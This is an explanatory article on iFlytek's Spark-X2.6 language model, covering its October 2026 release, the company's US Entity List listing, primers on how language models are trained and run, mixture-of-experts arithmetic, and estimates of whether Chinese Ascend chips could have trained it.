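# iFlytek's Spark-X2.6, a large language model trained on Chinese computing hardware

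## The October 2026 release and the ideas needed to follow it

Spark-X2.6 is a large language model, a neural network that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. The Chinese company iFlytek released it on 22 October 2026. iFlytek says it both trained the model and now runs it entirely on Chinese accelerators, an approach it calls "fully domestic computing". An accelerator, or card, is a chip or board built for neural-network arithmetic, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Huawei Ascend.

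The release took place at the company's tenth developer festival, in Beijing, where its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, presented two models and a system that divides work between them. Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing* (2026) reports that the larger model has 293 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and uses 30 billion of them to process any one piece of text. It can take in 1 million such pieces at once, and iFlytek has installed it on a Chinese cluster of 10,000 cards. The smaller model has about 4 billion parameters, which Liu presented as the threshold size for running directly on a PC, a car's computer or a robot, according to the business news outlet Jiemian's *要“用得起”也要“用得好”，科大讯飞为行业重算AI“成本账* (2026).

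The system that joins the 4B model on the device to the cloud model decides where each task runs. A task can run on the user's device alone, in the cloud alone, or on both together, according to *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6，端侧4B小模型本地处理敏感信息* (吕, 2026), a release-day report for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. In one demonstration, the 4B model found the company names and bank accounts in a purchasing contract and masked them on the device. The cloud model then reviewed the masked text, and the device put the names back.

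Global Times reports that iFlytek "released and open-sourced" Spark-X2.6, but only versions of the 4B model were in the download collection that iFlytek's model team keeps on the sharing site Hugging Face on release day. The collection, XHToken's *Spark-X2.6*, held six repositories and did not include the 1.7-billion-parameter model that 界面 also counts in the X2.6 family. 吕 noted the same day that iFlytek had not disclosed which chip it used for training.

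### iFlytek and the US Entity List

iFlytek comes from speech technology. LLM Reference's *Spark X2.5 293B* (2026), an entry in a database of language models, gives 1999 as its founding year and Hefei, the capital of Anhui province in eastern China, as its seat. Twenty years after the founding, Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* still described it simply as a maker of voice recognition software.

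The blacklist in that headline is the Entity List, a US government register of foreign organisations that may not receive US-controlled goods without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added iFlytek and 27 other Chinese organisations, effective 9 October 2019. Twenty of the 28 were public security bodies in the Xinjiang region, and eight were companies. The rule cites human rights abuses against Muslim minorities there, including Uighurs and Kazakhs, through arbitrary mass detention and advanced surveillance technology. It lists the companies for "enabling" these abuses, but it makes that finding for all eight together and does not set out what iFlytek in particular did.

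Anyone who wants to supply iFlytek with an item subject to US export regulations needs a licence, even if the seller is already inside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications with a presumption that it will deny them, except for a few categories such as equipment for protection against chemical and biological agents. The presumption applies to Nvidia's accelerators.

Most of iFlytek's rivals in language models could buy Nvidia's best cards until October 2022, when Washington restricted advanced AI chips for China as a whole. iFlytek's listing in 2019 gave it reason, about three years earlier, to expect that its supply of American hardware would fail, and so to start early on the slow work of adapting its software to other hardware. That suggests a motive, but the listing cannot be the whole explanation of what iFlytek did next, because three other AI companies, SenseTime,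 Megvii and Yitu, went on the list on the same day.

界面 reports that iFlytek turned to Chinese computing platforms relatively early and has trained and run its models on them since. Its main platform, Feixing, is a joint project with Huawei based on Ascend chips, according to 华龙网's *从科大讯飞“1024”开发者节 看全国产AI的技术跃迁和落地实践* (2026), a report from the Chongqing news site Hualong. The choice slowed training. Liu told the festival that iFlytek had often needed a year to train a major version that took other developers three months. He added that training is now four times as fast, which, if accurate, would just make up the difference.

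### The Spark models since late 2025

Spark-X2.6 is the fifth release in about a year in a series of models that iFlytek says it trained on Chinese hardware. A dash in the table means the reports used here give no figure for that model.

| Model | Released | Parameters (total / active) | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark X1.5 | November 2025 | 293B / 30B | – |
| Spark X2 | February 2026 | – | – |
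| Spark X2-VL | June 2026 | – | – |
| Spark-X2.5 | September 2026 | 293B / 30B | 256K tokens |
| Spark-X2.5, small models | September 2026 | 4B and 1.7B | 1M tokens |
| Spark-X2.6 | October 2026 | 293B / 30B | 1M tokens |
| Spark-X2.6-4B | October 2026 | 4B | 1M tokens |

Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils "Spark X1.5" Deep Reasoning Model* (2025) gives the figures for X1.5 and repeats the claim of "zero NVIDIA content". X2-VL handles images as well as text. *国产算力新突破*, a report on X2-VL from the Chinese technology site ITBear, describes the type of network but doesn't give its size. For X2.5, the National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) bulletin *讯飞星火X2.5正式发布，基于全国产算力完成全流程训练及推理* (2026) repeats iFlytek's own announcement of 7 September. The 256K figure is less well supported because it comes from LLM Reference, not from an iFlytek document, though 吕 gives it some support by describing X2.6's million-token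 window as an expansion.

The advertised parameter count has stayed the same since X1.5, and X2.6 followed X2.5 by only about 45 days. The networks may still differ internally, but any improvement has to come from design, data or training rather than size. The small models had a million-token context window in September, some weeks before the large one, which is a little odd.

### How a model comes to be

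A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed list. For example, it might split "unmasking" into "un", "mask" and "ing". The list for the small X2.5 model has 131,072 entries, according to litert-community's *Spark-X2.5-4B*, a page that offers a converted copy of the model. SparkLLM's *Spark-X2.5* (2026), the project page of iFlytek's model team, states that the new 4B model keeps exactly the same architecture, so such figures apply to both.

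Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The 4B model has 4.11 billion of them, which take up about 8.2 gigabytes at two bytes each. About 336 million, or 8%, are in a table that turns each token's number into a vector (a row of numbers) that the network can calculate with. The table has 131,072 rows, one for each entry in the token list, and each row holds 2,560 parameters.

Pre-training turns the network's random initial parameters into useful ones. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If the text is "the capital of Anhui is Hefei" and "Hefei" is a single token, a probability of 0.1 for "Hefei" gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1. The program shifts each parameter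 slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with more text. iFlytek trained its two small X2.5 models on about 20 trillion tokens, according to *科大讯飞星火X2.5-4B、1.7B开源* (2026), a report from the technology news site Kuai Keji (快科技). That is nearly 5,000 tokens for each parameter of the larger model.

A model at this stage continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of a helpful answer. iFlytek's team publishes models from this stage separately, such as XHToken's *Spark-X2.5-4B-Base*, for developers who want to continue the training themselves.

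Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. A developer might collect thousands of requests such as "summarise this email", each paired with a good answer, and apply the same loss to the answers. The network then becomes more likely to respond to requests with answers like those in the examples.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers, only a way to score the model's attempts. For example, the model might write eight solutions to a programming task with automatic tests, and two might pass. The training program then raises the probability of the token sequences in those two and lowers that of the other six. This method suits work with tools, where many routes may lead to a correct result and nobody has written out the best one. It takes a lot of computation because the model must produce every attempt in full before the program can score it. Developers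 call fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together post-training, and SparkLLM attributes the new 4B model's gains over its predecessor to better post-training.

### What happens when it runs

Inference is the use of a finished model, whose parameters stay fixed. The network computes probabilities for the next token from the text so far, and a program picks a token and appends it to the text. This repeats for each token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 rounds.

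The distinction between training and inference matters because iFlytek's main claim covers both. Training demands more of the hardware. The cards have to store each parameter, its current correction and usually some running averages of past corrections, and thousands of cards must exchange results at every step. A company can therefore train a model on American cards and then run it on Chinese ones. 界面 quotes Liu as saying that only a model trained on Chinese computing power counts as truly independent.

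Attention lets a network use earlier tokens when processing the current one. Each layer (the 4B model has 36) computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, the layer multiplies its query with the key of each earlier token to get a score, divides the score by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. It then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight.

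In the sentence "The buyer shall pay the supplier on receipt of its invoice", a trained network should draw mainly on "supplier" when it processes "its". The vectors in the 4B model have 256 numbers, so the model divides each score by 16, the square root of 256. If "supplier" scores 48 and "buyer" scores 16, this gives 3 and 1. The conversion then raises the constant *e* to each number and divides each result by their total. If all the other words are ignored, the weights are 0.88 for "supplier" and 0.12 for "buyer".

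Keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so it would be wasteful to compute them afresh in every round. Inference programs store them in memory instead, and this store is the KV cache. *Spark X2.5 4B GGUF*, a page for a compressed copy of the small X2.5 model, works out how large it gets. Of the 36 layers, 27 look back only 512 tokens, so their share stops growing almost at once. The other nine attend to the whole text. Each keeps four keys and four values per token, every one of them 256 numbers of two bytes:

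9 layers × 4 × 256 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 36 KiB per token

A text of 128,000 tokens then needs 4.5 GiB of memory, less than the model's parameters take up. A million tokens need 36 GiB, more than four times as much as the parameters. If all 36 layers attended to the whole text, a million tokens would need 144 GiB.

The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once, including what it has written. 快科技 gives the example of loading a complete after-sales manual into the small X2.5 model. A customer who used another maker's consumables asks whether he can exchange a device that failed ten days after purchase. The answer depends on the rules for returns, faults and exceptions, which are in different chapters, and a model with a short window could not have considered them all at once. Tasks with many steps, such as programming with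 tools, also fill the window, because each command and its output add to the text that the model must consider at the next step. iFlytek calls these long-horizon tasks.

The 293B model is a mixture of experts. In a dense network, such as the 4B model, every token passes through all the parameters of every layer. A mixture of experts splits part of each layer into many sub-networks, called experts, and adds a small router that scores them for each token. In a hypothetical layer with 64 experts, the router might select the four with the highest scores. Only those four compute, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The 293B model uses 30 billion parameters for each token, about a tenth of its total. The arithmetic per token is therefore close to that of a dense model with 30 billion parameters, but the cards must still hold all 293 billion because the next token may use different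 experts. The design does not shrink the KV cache, which belongs to attention rather than to the experts.

Open weights are trained parameters that anyone may download and run under a stated licence. The 4B model's download page, SparkLLM's *Spark-X2.6-4B*, lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. A firm can copy that model to a laptop and keep using it offline, whatever iFlytek later decides. A model is "open source" in the strict sense only if its developer also releases the code and the information about the data that another developer would need to build it again.

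## The 293-billion-parameter model and what has been disclosed about it

iFlytek put no weights for the 293B model into its download collection on release day, so nobody outside the company could open a file and count the layers or experts. The usual substitute is a technical report, and iFlytek does not seem to have published one for this model. It did publish one for a speech model that it announced the same day. *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), by the iFlytek Spark Audio Team, gives the sizes of that model's two parts, the amount of audio in its training (13 million hours) and the order of the training stages. For the 293B model, iFlytek has given two parameter counts, a context length and some claims about efficiency. The two counts still allow a good deal of arithmetic.

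### One token in a mixture-of-experts layer

Suppose the token "invoice" reaches a mixture-of-experts layer. By then it is a vector *x* of perhaps several thousand numbers, and attention has already mixed in information from earlier tokens. The router holds one vector of the same length for each expert. It multiplies *x* with each of these, number by number, and adds up the products, which gives one score per expert. It keeps the *k* highest scores and converts them into weights that add up to 1, using the same exponential rule as attention. The layer's output is

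*y* = Σ *gᵢ*(*x*) · *Eᵢ*(*x*)

where the sum runs over the *k* selected experts. *Eᵢ*(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, a small network that turns one vector into another of the same length, and *gᵢ*(*x*) is its weight. The other experts have a weight of zero, so the cards skip them altogether.

If *k* is 2 and the two best scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the vectors had only two numbers and the two experts returned (4, 0) and (0, 10), *y* would be (2.9, 2.7). The network adds *y* to *x* and passes the sum to the next layer, whose own router selects experts again. A layer that selects four of 64 experts has 635,376 combinations, so the network can treat different tokens quite differently with the same amount of computation.

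Noam Shazeer and colleagues introduced this sparse layer in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). Developers have since varied it, some by adding a shared expert that processes every token. iFlytek has not said which variant it uses.

### Load balancing and traffic between cards

Without a correction, a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that happens to score well early in training receives more tokens, so it improves faster and scores even higher. The experts that receive few tokens take up memory but contribute almost nothing.

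One remedy is a penalty in the training loss. William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Shazeer used this one in *Switch Transformers* (2021):

*N* · Σ *fᵢPᵢ*

*N* is the number of experts, *fᵢ* the share of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *Pᵢ* the average probability that the router gives it. With 64 experts, the sum is 1 if the spread is perfectly even and 64 if every token goes to one expert with certainty. The training program adds a small multiple of this sum to the ordinary loss. Too large a multiple pushes tokens towards experts that suit them badly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has instead used a small correction to each expert's score, which the training program raises when the expert gets too few tokens and lowers when it gets too many.

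Balance also matters for speed, because a model of this size has its experts spread across many cards. If 64 cards hold one expert each and a batch has 16,000 tokens that each need four experts, there are 64,000 assignments, or 1,000 per card when spread evenly. If one expert receives 3,000, its card takes three times as long, and the other cards have to wait for it before the next layer can start.

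A card also has to send each token's vector to the cards that hold the selected experts, and those cards send their results back. With vectors of 6,000 two-byte numbers, four experts per token and 50 layers (all hypothetical values), this moves up to 4.8 MB per token. A training step over 4 million tokens would move up to about 19 TB, and the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the parameters, repeats the traffic. A dense model doesn't need this exchange, although it needs other kinds of communication once it is too large for one card.

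### The arithmetic for 293 billion parameters

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of parameters active | 30 ÷ 293 | about 10% |
| Operations per token, inference | 2 × 30 billion | 60 billion |
| Operations per token, training | 6 × 30 billion | 180 billion |
| Weights at 16 bits | 293 billion × 2 bytes | 586 GB |
| Weights at 8 bits | 293 billion × 1 byte | 293 GB |
| Training state | 293 billion × 16 bytes | 4.7 TB |

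The factor of 2 is there because each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as much computation, since the backward pass takes roughly twice as much as the forward one. These figures exclude the computation attention uses to compare each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text and can make up most of the computation in very long contexts.

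The weights alone need ten 64 GB cards at 16 bits per parameter, or five at 8 bits. Training needs far more memory. A common recipe stores each parameter twice, in 2 bytes for fast arithmetic and in 4 bytes so that tiny corrections are not lost to rounding. It also stores the current correction in 2 bytes and two running averages of past corrections in 4 bytes each. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state needs at least 74 cards, not counting activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

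Training can use less memory. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), China Telecom's technical report on a rival family of models, describes training with Muon, which usually keeps only one running average. This would take about 12 bytes per parameter, so the 293B model would fit on 55 cards.

A cluster of that size would still be too slow to train the model in practice. If the large model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, the figure 快科技 gives for the small X2.5 models, training would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each card sustained 100 trillion operations per second, that would take about 15 years on 74 cards and about six weeks on 10,000.

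### How well the design suits Chinese chips

A dense model with 293 billion parameters would need almost ten times as many operations per token as this sparse one. A sparse model suits a company whose cards calculate more slowly than Nvidia's best because it can store much more in its parameters than the cards could process for every token at a practical speed.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a card can read its own memory, remains a constraint. A card that can perform 300 trillion operations per second but read only 1.5 trillion bytes per second must perform 200 operations for each byte it reads to stay busy. A two-byte parameter provides two operations per token, or one per byte, so the card must use each parameter for about 200 tokens per read. In a dense model, a batch of 200 tokens is enough. In a layer that selects four of 64 experts for each token, each expert receives only a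 sixteenth of the tokens on average, so the batch must grow to 3,200. Larger batches need more memory for activations in training, or for the KV caches of more users in inference.

China Telecom's experience shows that this is a practical problem. Its Xing4.1-Preview is the closest published comparison to the 293B model. It has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and a million-token context. China Telecom trained it on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C cards. The team found the 910C strong in matrix arithmetic but relatively short of memory bandwidth and of capacity for simpler vector operations, according to *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), in which the Chinese news site QbitAI (量子位) summarizes the technical report.

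The team therefore compared two networks with about the same number of parameters, one with 60 layers and narrow experts and the other with 45 layers and wider experts. Wider experts give the card larger blocks of matrix arithmetic, and fewer layers mean less routing, scheduling and rescaling of vectors. The wider, shallower network trained about 10% faster. How well a mixture of experts suits such a chip can therefore depend on the number of layers and the width of the experts, and iFlytek has not disclosed these for its own model.

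The links between cards also forced China Telecom to give up the common method of dividing the layers among groups of cards that work in relay. It instead split the parameters among the cards within each fast-linked group and kept a full copy of them in every group, so that only the updates had to cross the slower links. 量子位 reports that dropping the relay increased training speed by 16.1%.

China Telecom also set a ceiling of 20 billion active parameters. An agent, a model that works through a task with tools, calls the network many times in a row, so delays add up. The 293B model needs about three-quarters more arithmetic per token than Xing4.1-Preview, which is a drawback for the coding and tool work that iFlytek emphasises. The extra active parameters may, however, make each step better.

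### Four versions at one size

iFlytek gave the same two parameter counts for X1.5, X2.5 and X2.6. X2 very likely shares them.

Training memory probably does not explain why the parameter count stayed the same. A trillion-parameter model would have a training state of 16 TB, enough to fill the memory of 250 cards, and *科大讯飞1024开发者节猛攒大招* (2026), from the technology site IT Home (IT之家), reports that the delivery company Meituan and others have already trained models of that size on Chinese hardware. Keeping the same size lets engineers reuse the work of fitting the network to a cluster, including placing its experts and tuning its calculations, for the next version.

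A developer can improve much about the model without adding parameters, starting with the amount and mixture of training data. Even 20 trillion tokens would be only about 68 for each of the 293 billion parameters, against nearly 5,000 for the 4B model, so the larger model could probably benefit from more data. *科大讯飞星火X2.5模型发布* (2026), an IT Home bulletin on China.com (中华网), reports that X2.5 covers more than 200 languages and improves on coding and agent work, both of which depend heavily on what the training text contains.

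The context window can also grow without adding parameters. Many models mark a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors through angles that depend on the position. A network trained only on texts of up to 256,000 tokens has not been trained on the angles for greater distances. Developers usually slow the rotation so that a million positions fit within the range of angles already covered, then train further on long texts. This further training uses few tokens compared with pre-training. 快科技 puts the long-text data for the small X2.5 models in the hundreds of billions of tokens, at most about 5% of their total. However, each long text requires a lot of memory and computation for attention.

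Reinforcement learning is the third route, and perhaps the most important one for agents. A network that solves a programming task in one attempt out of ten already has what it needs to solve it, and training can make the successful steps more likely. 界面 lists the computation needed to produce these attempts among the obstacles iFlytek faced on Chinese chips, along with memory for long contexts and the need for better data on code and tools.

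### From scratch or from an earlier model?

iFlytek's publications do not establish whether X2.6 started from random parameters or from those of an earlier Spark model. The same size fits either possibility, because a developer can continue training an old network or start a new one with the same design.

The reports disagree on what Liu said about the training. 吕 writes that X2.6 took about two to three months, while 界面 quotes Liu as saying that it took two to three rounds of training. If it took months, the training began by 22 August, at least two weeks before X2.5 came out. X2.6 could then have started from X2.5 only if iFlytek had a usable version of X2.5 some weeks before its release, which is quite possible.

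By the estimate above, two to three months would be long enough for a complete training run on 10,000 cards. But iFlytek has not disclosed how many cards it used for training, and the 10,000-card cluster in the press reports serves users. 澎湃新闻's *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6及系列产品，推动全国产AI迈向规模化应用* (2026), an account of the launch from the Shanghai news site The Paper, limits the fourfold training speedup that Liu claims to very long contexts. Pre-training normally uses mostly shorter texts, so it would gain less. The speedup would cut the former year to three months only if it applied to the whole run, so Liu's claim is weaker support for a complete run than it seems.

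Continued training from X2.5 is the more likely explanation, given the unchanged size, the longer window and the 45 days between releases. Published weights would allow a direct test, because networks that start from different random numbers end up with unrelated parameters even if they behave alike, whereas continued training leaves the parameters recognisably close to the original model's. If X2.6 was built this way, the claim of fully domestic computing must also hold for every earlier model it was built from. iFlytek says X2.5 was trained entirely on Chinese hardware, according to 科学网's *讯飞星火X2.5发布，重点提升代码与智能体能力* (2026), a China Science Daily report on the science news site ScienceNet.

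### What iFlytek has not disclosed

The following facts about the 293B model do not appear in any of the launch reports, including 澎湃新闻's, which is one of the fullest.

| Undisclosed fact | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Number of layers, width of the vectors | Delay per token, traffic between cards |
| Number of experts, number selected per token | Batch size that keeps the cards busy |
| Type of attention | Memory and time for a million-token text |
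| Number of training tokens | Total computation, plausible size of the cluster |
| Sources of the training data | Whether test questions or other models' output were in it |
| Starting point of the training | Whether the hardware claim must cover earlier versions |
| Safety tests and their results | How the model handles dangerous requests and misuse of its tools |

iFlytek has not disclosed the large model's type of attention, which can substantially affect how fast a model processes long inputs. Xing4.1-Preview compresses its stored keys and values, and each token attends only to the earlier positions that a small index selects as relevant. In China Telecom's simulation with 256,000 tokens of context, this combination processed input up to 4.68 times as fast as compression alone. The 4B model limits attention in a different way in most of its layers, but iFlytek has not said whether the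 large model does the same.

The launch reports contain no results from tests of how the model responds to harmful requests. iFlytek has probably run such tests, because China has required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023. The launch material prominently uses the word *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, but mostly in the sense of security. Liu used it to refer to keeping sensitive data on the user's device.

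## Which Chinese chips were used, and how far the claim can be checked

"Fully domestic computing" combines several claims, and only some of them may be true of a given model. A developer might pre-train on American cards and fine-tune on Chinese ones, or do both on Chinese-designed cards that contain Korean memory. iFlytek is more specific about some of these points than others.

| Part of the claim | What iFlytek asserts for its recent models |
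|---|---|
| Pre-training | Chinese computing power only |
| Post-training | Chinese computing power only (stated for X2.5, implied for X2.6) |
| Inference | Chinese computing power only |
| Software | "Full-stack" control, with no list of components |
| Manufacture of the chips and their memory | Nothing in the launch reports |

According to 每日经济新闻, iFlytek used Chinese computing power for the "full process" of training the previous model, X2.5. That should include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A China Education News report, *国产大模型加速走进教育一线* (2026), says that iFlytek trained X2.6 on fully domestic computing power, but does not specify which training stages this covers. iFlytek is unlikely to have moved a stage to foreign cards in the six weeks between the two releases.

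The software claim is vaguer. Training needs a framework, a program that turns the description of a network into instructions for the chips. Chinese chips can run foreign frameworks. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes training on Huawei's chips with code written for PyTorch, which began at Facebook, and a method borrowed from Nvidia's Megatron-LM. China Telecom used MindSpore, Huawei's framework. iFlytek hasn't said which framework it used. The framework's origin matters less than that of the chips, because a developer that already has a copy of open-source software can keep using it whatever the US government decides.

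The word "domestic" is least accurate for the chips' manufacture. Huawei designs its Ascend chips in China, but in October 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights reported that samples of the Ascend 910C contained processor dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Other Ascend dies come from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. A cluster of cards with these foreign parts meets iFlytek's definition because it contains no Nvidia accelerators, but China could not necessarily build another using only its own parts.

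### From Feixing to X2.6

iFlytek and Huawei launched the first Feixing platform in October 2023 as a base for clusters of 10,000 Ascend cards, and announced a larger successor a year later. In January 2024 iFlytek released Spark V3.5, which it said it had trained on the first platform. China Education News also credits Feixing with training and running X2.6. That is the most direct public link between the new model and Huawei's chips, although the sentence is the reporter's and not a quotation from iFlytek. It also leaves the generation open, because Feixing's "Ascend ecosystem" could include anything from the 910B of 2023 to the new Ascend 950.

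iFlytek needs three to six months to get each new mainstream algorithm running on Chinese cards, according to *刘庆峰交出科大讯飞半张AI答卷* (2026), a column on the technology site DoNews. The column also reports Liu's figures for efficiency, which rose from 30% to 84% for reinforcement learning with long chains of reasoning and from 30% to 93% for mixture-of-experts training. It gives no baseline, but the figures are much more likely to be speeds relative to some Nvidia system than shares of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. Huawei and the Shenzhen institute reached only about a third of peak when training large mixture-of-experts models on Ascend.

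At a results briefing for investors on 29 April 2026, iFlytek said it planned to release a flagship model on the Ascend 950 platform in October, 吕 reports. Liu admitted at the briefing that Chinese chips were holding back training on very long texts, and said that joint work with Huawei should bring results in October.

iFlytek released the model on time but did not mention the Ascend 950. 吕 concluded that nobody could yet confirm whether X2.6 used it. iFlytek's promise in April was also ambiguous, since a model "on the Ascend 950 platform" could be trained on older cards and served on new ones.

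Huawei's timetable makes it rather unlikely that iFlytek trained the model on the 950. In September 2025 Huawei announced the 950PR for early 2026 and the 950DT, the version meant for training, for the last quarter of 2026. If training took two to three months, it began in August at the latest, before that quarter had started. iFlytek would then have needed either large numbers of early 950DT samples or the 950PR, which has much slower memory. It more likely used an older Ascend chip for most of the training, and the 910B and 910C are the obvious candidates.

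iFlytek also works with chips from two other Chinese designers. 界面 reports that it has adapted large-model training to Cambricon's MLU590 and Hygon's BW1000 and improved its efficiency there. Adapting means rewriting the basic calculations for each chip and checking that the results stay accurate. The report does not connect either chip with X2.6. For iFlytek the benefit may be mainly one of supply, because Huawei has many customers for a limited number of cards.

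### Memory, bandwidth and arithmetic

Huawei publishes fewer details of its chips than Nvidia does, and the figures vary between sources. The table gives each chip's arithmetic speed in trillions of operations per second on 16-bit numbers, except for the 950, for which Huawei announced an 8-bit figure.

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 64 GB | about 1.6 TB/s | roughly 300–400, depending on version |
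| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 600–752 |
| Ascend 950PR (announced) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1,000 at 8 bits |
| Ascend 950DT (announced) | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 1,000 at 8 bits |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 990 |

The lower figure for the 910C comes from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which lists totals for whole systems. Dividing these totals by the number of chips gives 600 trillion operations and 128 GB for the 910C, and 990 trillion and 80 GB for the H100. Huawei's engineers gave the higher figure, 752 trillion, in a 2025 paper on serving language models. Chips often calculate about half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so the 950 may be no faster than the 910C in 16-bit training. The 950's advantage would be in 8-bit training and, for the 950DT, in bandwidth.

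A "card" can mean either a whole 910C package or one of the two dies inside it, because software usually treats each die as a separate device. This is why *SLAI T-Rex* gives the memory of a 910C as 64 GB, half the figure in the table. A "10,000-card" cluster could therefore contain 10,000 packages or 5,000, and iFlytek has not said how it counts.

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix384 connects 384 of its 910C chips across 48 servers, and each chip can read any other's memory over a special network, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* puts the system's speed at 230 quadrillion operations per second, compared with 162 quadrillion for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The Nvidia system has 72 chips, less than a fifth as many.

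Limited memory bandwidth, a common explanation for the difficulties on Chinese hardware, fits the 910B in the table better than the 910C. Liu told the festival that it had made training on very long texts slow. The 910B has only half the bandwidth of an H100, but the 910C has almost the same bandwidth as the H100 and lower arithmetic throughput. The 910C therefore needs roughly 190 to 235 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units fully used, against nearly 300 for the H100. If iFlytek trained X2.6 on the 910C, peak bandwidth alone cannot explain a disadvantage against the H100, and how much of that bandwidth the software uses would matter more.

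### Would the training fit into two to three months?

A rough calculation can show whether the claim is physically plausible. Pre-training on 20 trillion tokens, at 6 operations per active parameter per token, would take the 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations estimated earlier. The calculation is only illustrative, because it takes the token count from the small X2.5 models and the figure of 10,000 cards from Feixing's advertised size.

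3.6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 cards × 112 trillion per second) = 3.2 million seconds, or about 37 days

The assumed 112 trillion useful operations per second is 30% of about 375 trillion, the peak for one die of the 910C by Huawei's figures. The 30% figure comes from *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a report by Huawei's Pangu team on a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters. The team reached 30.0% utilisation, meaning that the calculations the model required used that share of the chips' peak computing capacity. *SLAI T-Rex* reports 34.22% utilisation on the 910C.

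Measured speeds suggest that 112 trillion is optimistic for a large mixture of experts. The Pangu team processed 1.46 million tokens per second on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Its model uses 39 billion parameters per token, so the same factor of 6 gives about 57 trillion useful operations per second on each chip. The formula leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which explains part of the gap between this and the reported 30%.

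Meituan's figures for *LongCat-2.0* imply a similar speed. The model page reports "millions of accelerator-days" for more than 35 trillion tokens, with about 48 billion active parameters. That comes to about 10²⁵ operations. If "millions" means at least two million, each accelerator averaged no more than about 58 trillion operations per second, including time lost to interruptions.

Small models run faster because they need less communication between cards. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on 128 cards of the 910B, which processed 2.8 trillion tokens in about 28 days. If the model was the 1.9-billion-parameter one that the Chinese video company Bilibili released in 2024, which was trained on the same number of tokens, each card performed about 103 trillion useful operations per second.

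| Basis for the speed | Useful operations per card, per second | Days for 20 trillion tokens on 10,000 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed 30% utilisation | 112 trillion | 37 |
| Small model on the 910B | 103 trillion | 40 |
| LongCat-2.0 | at most 58 trillion | at least 72 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 57 trillion | 73 |

Pre-training from scratch would therefore take between five weeks and two and a half months. This fits the two to three months that 吕 reports, although the slower speeds would leave little or no time for post-training unless the whole effort took close to three months. If Liu really said "two to three rounds" of training, as 界面 reports, there is no reported duration to compare this estimate with.

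The 45 days between X2.5 and X2.6 are a tighter limit. Even by the fastest estimate, about a week would remain for training on long texts, reinforcement learning and testing, so iFlytek almost certainly did not finish X2.5 and then train X2.6 from random parameters.

An August announcement makes a shared origin more likely. iFlytek's president, Wu Xiaoru, told investors on 21 August that the company would present a new main model at the October festival and release an interim version at the end of August, according to *科大讯飞将于今年全球1024开发者节推出全新主力通用大模型* (2026), a bulletin from the business news site Yicai. X2.5, released on 7 September, was presumably the interim version, so the two releases look like stages of one project. This fits the view that X2.6 continued X2.5's training.

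The estimate depends heavily on the size of the cluster. With 2,000 cards instead of 10,000, pre-training at the slower speeds would take about a year, which is how long Liu says major versions often used to take. The calculation also can't be used to tell whether the cards were Chinese or American, because about 1,400 H100s at 40% utilisation could process the same 20 trillion tokens in 75 days.

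Training runs completed by other developers are better evidence of feasibility. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. By the same formula, this took 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the number assumed for the 293B model in the illustration. Ascend chips could therefore handle a run of that size a year and a half before iFlytek released X2.6.

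### Other models trained on Chinese chips

| Model | Published | Parameters (total / active) | Stages on the reported chips | Hardware named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 135B (dense) | Pre-training and post-training | 8,192 Ascend chips |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | 718B / 39B | All stages | About 6,000 Ascend chips |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | 1.6T / 48B | Full training run | "AI ASIC superpods" |
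| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, specialised version | July 2026 | 1.6T / not given here | Continued pre-training and fine-tuning | Ascend 910C |
| Spark-X2.6 | October 2026 | 293B / 30B | All stages, by implication | None by iFlytek; Feixing in the press |
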